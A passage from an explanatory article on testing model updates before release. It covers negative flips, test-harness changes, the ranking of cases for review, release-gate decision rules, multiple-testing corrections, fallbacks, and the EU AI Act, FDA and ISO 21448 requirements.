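The overall accuracy and the test statistic are the same as before, but the error rate in outages has risen from 10% to 40%. McNemar's test on the outages alone gives 30²/30 = 30, which is far too large to be due to chance. The update does more harm than good if an error during an outage is more than 40/30 ≈ 1.33 times as harmful as an error on the intact network. If an outage error is ten times as harmful, the update prevents 40 units of harm and causes 300.

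### Negative flips in models that improve

Negative flips are common even when a new model is no worse than the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 image classifiers trained on the same photographs from different random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were negative flips, replacing one network with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network, with ResNet-152 still produced a negative flip rate of 3%.

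A new search method can also fail on questions that the old one handled, even when it does better overall. *RAGFlip* (Irankhah and Arif, 2026) compared BM25, a standard keyword search method, with three neural replacements. On 3,452 questions from the Natural Questions collection, BM25 placed a relevant passage among its first ten results for 1,600. E5, one of the neural methods, did so for 2,959 but failed on 63 that BM25 had handled. When only the first result counted, the neural methods lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of BM25's successes, depending on the method and the collection.

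Irankhah and Arif also made small changes to BM25's settings. On Natural Questions, these turned 20 to 23 of its 1,600 successes into failures, compared with 63 to 97 for the neural methods. A tester can therefore make a small change to the old system to estimate how many flips to expect from almost any update.

### Changes to the test software

Test results can also change when the model stays the same. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Each of the paper's 506 tests pairs a physically possible video with an impossible one, and the model has to identify the possible one. The paper's procedure, TetraState, runs each test with four settings for how much of the video the model uses at a time, and labels the test by how many of the four answers are right.

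The researchers found that the harness, the software that runs the tests and calculates the scores, had averaged empty entries into the scores. Fixing this raised accuracy, based on the majority of the four answers, from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 test labels changed, five for the worse and six for the better. Eight of these tests went from right in all four settings to wrong in all four, or the reverse.

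A second revision deliberately changed how the harness calculated scores. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, to 51.1%, although 114 tests got worse and only 100 got better. The number of tests with a correct majority fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy still rose because it excludes ties, and the number of tests with a clear majority fell from 470 to 442. Comparing only the majority answers before and after would have missed 43 of the 114 tests that got worse, because their majority did not change.

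If the company had updated the model and the harness together, testers could easily have attributed these changes to the model. The harness therefore needs its own version number, stored with every result. When the harness changes, testers should rerun the old model with the new harness before comparing the two models. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests, including past failures, after any change to the model, its instructions or the search ranking, and after major updates to the documents it searches.

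V-JEPA 2's accuracy in this test was no better than guessing, so a more capable model might show fewer changes. Huo and colleagues also caution that both revisions come from one system, and that they defined the comparison after seeing the changes.

### Which cases to check first

Unlike stored failures, fresh cases may not have correct answers yet. In a hospital, running both versions on thousands of records takes little time, but a doctor may need 10 to 15 minutes to check one prediction. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) proposes a way to choose which cases the doctor should check first.

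RiskBlend ranks cases using four signals:

- how close the case is to known negative flips in a separate labelled set
- how much the predicted probability changed between versions
- whether the prediction crossed the decision threshold or moved near it
- how much the most similar training cases changed

The program tests each signal on the labelled set and gives more weight to those that find negative flips earlier.

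The researchers measure success by the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). If m negative flips are at positions T₁ to Tₘ in a ranking of n cases, then

APFD = 1 − ΣTᵢ/(nm) + 1/(2n)

A random order scores about 0.5, and a ranking that puts a small number of flips first scores close to 1. Srinivasan and Raphael tested 80 combinations of dataset, classifier and type of update. RiskBlend had the highest average score in all 80, with means of 0.86 to 0.96 on the four datasets. It scored 0.13 to 0.22 higher on average than DeepGini, which starts with the cases on which the new version is least certain.

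However, DeepGini and the other two established methods in the comparison look only at the new version. A much simpler rule also uses both versions. If the old version was right and the new one is wrong, their predictions must differ, so a tester can find every negative flip by checking only the cases whose predicted class changed. In the example of 1,000 cases, 70 predictions changed if the model gives yes/no answers. Checking those 70 first, in random order, would give an APFD of about 0.965. The published comparison doesn't include this rule, so it doesn't show how much the more complex ranking improves on it.

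When there are too many changed predictions to check them all, the tester can start with those in dangerous regimes, and RiskBlend could help order them. But changed predictions don't include the 60 cases that both versions got wrong, so the tester still needs a random sample from each regime to estimate the new version's error rate.

### Four decision rules

A release gate is a procedure for deciding from test results whether to release a new version. Some gates use flips, which are tests whose result changed between versions. For example, *AgentDevel* (2026) describes a procedure that makes one new version of an AI agent at a time, counts the tests that changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass, and promotes or discards the version. The four rules below differ on how many repairs justify a new failure, which the counts alone don't determine.

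In the earlier grid example, model A had error rates of 1% in normal hours, 5% under heavy load and 40% during outages. Model B's rates were 2%, 4% and 10%. The limits, costs and case result in this table are invented.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average, all errors equal | 155 errors | 216 errors | A |
| Lowest average, outage errors count ten times | 515 | 306 | B |
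| Error limits of 3% (normal), 8% (heavy load) and 15% (outage) | Exceeds the outage limit | Within all three limits | B |
| Lowest error rate in the worst regime | 40% | 10% | B |
| Must pass case 147 | Passes | Fails | A |

An average weighted by harm is defensible when people can estimate how much harm each kind of error does and are willing to trade one kind for another. But enough small gains can outweigh a serious loss. If an error during an outage counts ten times as much as one in normal hours, a version that eliminated all 190 of B's errors in normal hours could make 18 more errors than B during outages and still score better, even though its error rate in outages would be 28%, compared with B's 10%.

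Separate limits prevent such trades. They suit regimes with a known requirement, such as the number of unexpected overloads that operators can handle. The rule must specify whether the measured error rate has to be below the limit or the test has to show that the true rate is below it. B's measured rate of 10% in outages is below the 15% limit, but its 95% interval extends to 17%. With the same measured rate over 200 independent outage hours (20 errors), the interval would end just below 15%.

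A rule based on the worst regime is useful when nobody knows the future mix of conditions, because overall error is a weighted average of the regime errors and can't exceed the worst one. The rule also makes sense when the regimes affect different people, because fewer errors for one group don't compensate another. But errors in the other regimes don't affect the decision. A model with a 9% error rate in every regime would beat B, even though it would make 900 errors on the 10,000 hours, compared with B's 216.

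A 100% pass requirement suits cases where failure would cause severe harm, the correct answer is certain and a competent model can get it right. Song sets this requirement for an AI agent's safety rules and a 95% requirement for its quality rules. If the grader can't reach a verdict, the run counts as a failure under a safety rule but is excluded from the calculation under a quality rule. A wrongly labelled case with a 100% requirement would block every good version, so these cases need the most careful checking.

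In the last row of the table, A passes the required case but is far worse in outages. Passing such a case should therefore be necessary for release but not sufficient. A company that applied all the rules would release neither model until developers repaired B or restricted its use.

The choice of cases matters more than the number of checks on them. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tested release gates for code that language models had repaired after a software update. With typical inputs, a gate that applied every check still released 41% of the wrong repairs. The paper recommends adding unusual inputs, which another language model can suggest based on the update's release notes.

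For the grid, the company could reasonably require every version to pass the most serious stored cases and stay within the limits for dangerous regimes, then choose among the remaining versions by cost-weighted average. It should write down the limits and costs before it sees the results.

### Many gates can block good versions

Every extra test required for release is another chance for a good version to fail by bad luck. If a version is good enough in all 20 regimes but has a 5% chance of failing each regime's test, and the tests are independent, it will fail at least one 64% of the time. A rule that the measured error rate must not rise in any regime is far stricter, because a version exactly as good as the old one has about an even chance of looking worse in each regime and would pass all 20 tests only about once in a million tries.

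Testers can require stronger evidence of a decline in each test. Holm's method, which Irankhah and Arif used for some of their comparisons, sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%.

Correcting for the number of regimes tested makes real declines harder to detect. Suppose every changed case in a regime is a new error. In a single exact McNemar test, six such errors are enough for significance at the 0.05 level. With 20 regimes, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0025, which requires ten errors. In a dangerous regime, waiting for four more errors may be unacceptable.

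Another option is to retest a failed regime on fresh cases and block the version only if it fails again. In the example with 20 regimes, this reduces the chance of wrongly blocking a good version from 64% to about 5%. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, requiring two failures reduces the chance of blocking a bad version to 64%.

The burden of proof can therefore differ between regimes. In dangerous regimes, developers should have to show that the new version is good enough, and the company should accept some needless delays. In the others, the tester can block a release only with clear evidence of a substantial decline. Blocking a release can also be risky, because it keeps the old version and its known errors in use.

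### Protecting rare regimes can harm common ones

B does better than A in outages but makes 95 more errors in normal hours. If those are false alarms, operators may start to ignore the model, which could make it less useful in outages too. A rule that forbids any decline would prevent a company from replacing A with B, because B is slightly worse in normal hours. Allowing a small decline in the less dangerous regimes avoids this problem.

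Irankhah and Arif measured a similar trade-off. On Natural Questions, combining the results of BM25 and BGE, one of the neural search methods, reduced broken questions from 97 to 23 but also reduced the net gain over BM25 from 1,177 questions to 873. On another collection, HotpotQA, alternating between the two methods' results reduced broken questions and increased the net gain, so protecting old successes does not always lower the net gain.

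The grid company can also avoid much of the trade-off because it knows which regime it is in. Using A in normal hours and B at all other times would produce 95 + 16 + 10 = 121 errors over the 10,000 hours, fewer than either model alone. The company would then have to maintain two models and test the switches between them.

### What to do about a failed regime

When a version fails in one regime, the company can narrow the version's operational design domain to exclude that regime. This works only if the operator can recognize the regime in time, and it leaves the operator without a forecast, perhaps when one would be most useful. If the model is instead trained to abstain, it may also withhold answers that it used to get right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) therefore caps the share of correct answers that a model may lose when it learns to abstain.

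In a regime where the new version performs poorly, an exact solver, the old version or a person can serve as a fallback. The fallback needs testing in the same regime, because an untested fallback could be worse than the model it replaces. It also has to be fast enough to use.

Handing cases to the old version is harder when nobody has defined the regime where the new version fails. Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips, questions that the old version answers correctly and the new one gets wrong, in updates of language models. They used the models' confidence and differences between the two versions' outputs. In an experiment, sending the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version repaired some negative flips but lost some of the new version's correct answers. Only one of the three updates they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points on at most 164 programming problems,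 or about three problems. They also chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so the benefit in real use could be smaller.

Gathering more data is the right response when the test is inconclusive or the model was trained on too few examples. A grid company can simulate outages and calculate the correct answers, but a hospital may have to wait for more patients.

Retraining can help if the regime can be predicted from the model's inputs, but it can also create new negative flips, which are cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. To limit them, Yan and colleagues added a penalty for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on training cases that the old model got right. On ImageNet, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Giving more weight to the cases that the old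 model got right, without the penalty, reduced the flip rate only to 5.7%.

The retrained model is a new version and has to pass every gate again, with fresh cases for the regime that failed. If the model lacks information it needs, such as the temperature that determines a line's limit, more training on the same inputs won't solve the problem, so developers have to add the information or keep the regime excluded.

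### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's testing duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, requires providers to give the organizations using these systems instructions that include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is meant to be used. CMS's *EU AI Act questions and answers* explains that Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be sufficiently representative and have suitable statistical properties, including for those people or groups where applicable.

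The groups in these provisions are groups of people, not states of a machine. Another part of Article 10 is closer to operating regimes. It requires the data to reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used, as far as the system's purpose requires. None of these provisions sets a maximum error rate for a group or regime.

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*) and moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply, and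 on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I.

The amendment also clarifies what a safety component is. A system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A model meant to prevent dangerous line overloads would probably qualify, but one used only to make the grid more efficient would not.

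Testing by group often requires sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases. The amendment extends this permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary and subject to safeguards.

### FDA guidance and ISO 21448

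The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses both subgroup results and model updates in its nonbinding guidance for medical devices. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends reporting performance for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different ages or sexes, and for different clinical sites and equipment. Performance on each type of scanner, for example, is a result by operating regime.

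US law allows a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The test methods include acceptance criteria, so the manufacturer commits to the criteria for release before training the new version. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each one. Significant changes outside the plan generally need a new submission.

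ISO 21448, published in 2022, is an international standard for road vehicles. It deals with hazards that arise although no component has broken, for example when a camera system working as designed fails to recognize a pedestrian in low sun. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

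Developers have to show that the remaining risk from both hazardous areas is acceptably low. They test the system's response to known hazardous scenarios directly, as with a library of past failures or a regime such as rainy nights. To find unknown ones, they use varied simulations, random combinations of conditions and long test drives. When they find one, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and they can change the system or restrict its use. Under the standard, developers set and justify the acceptance criteria for a particular vehicle themselves.
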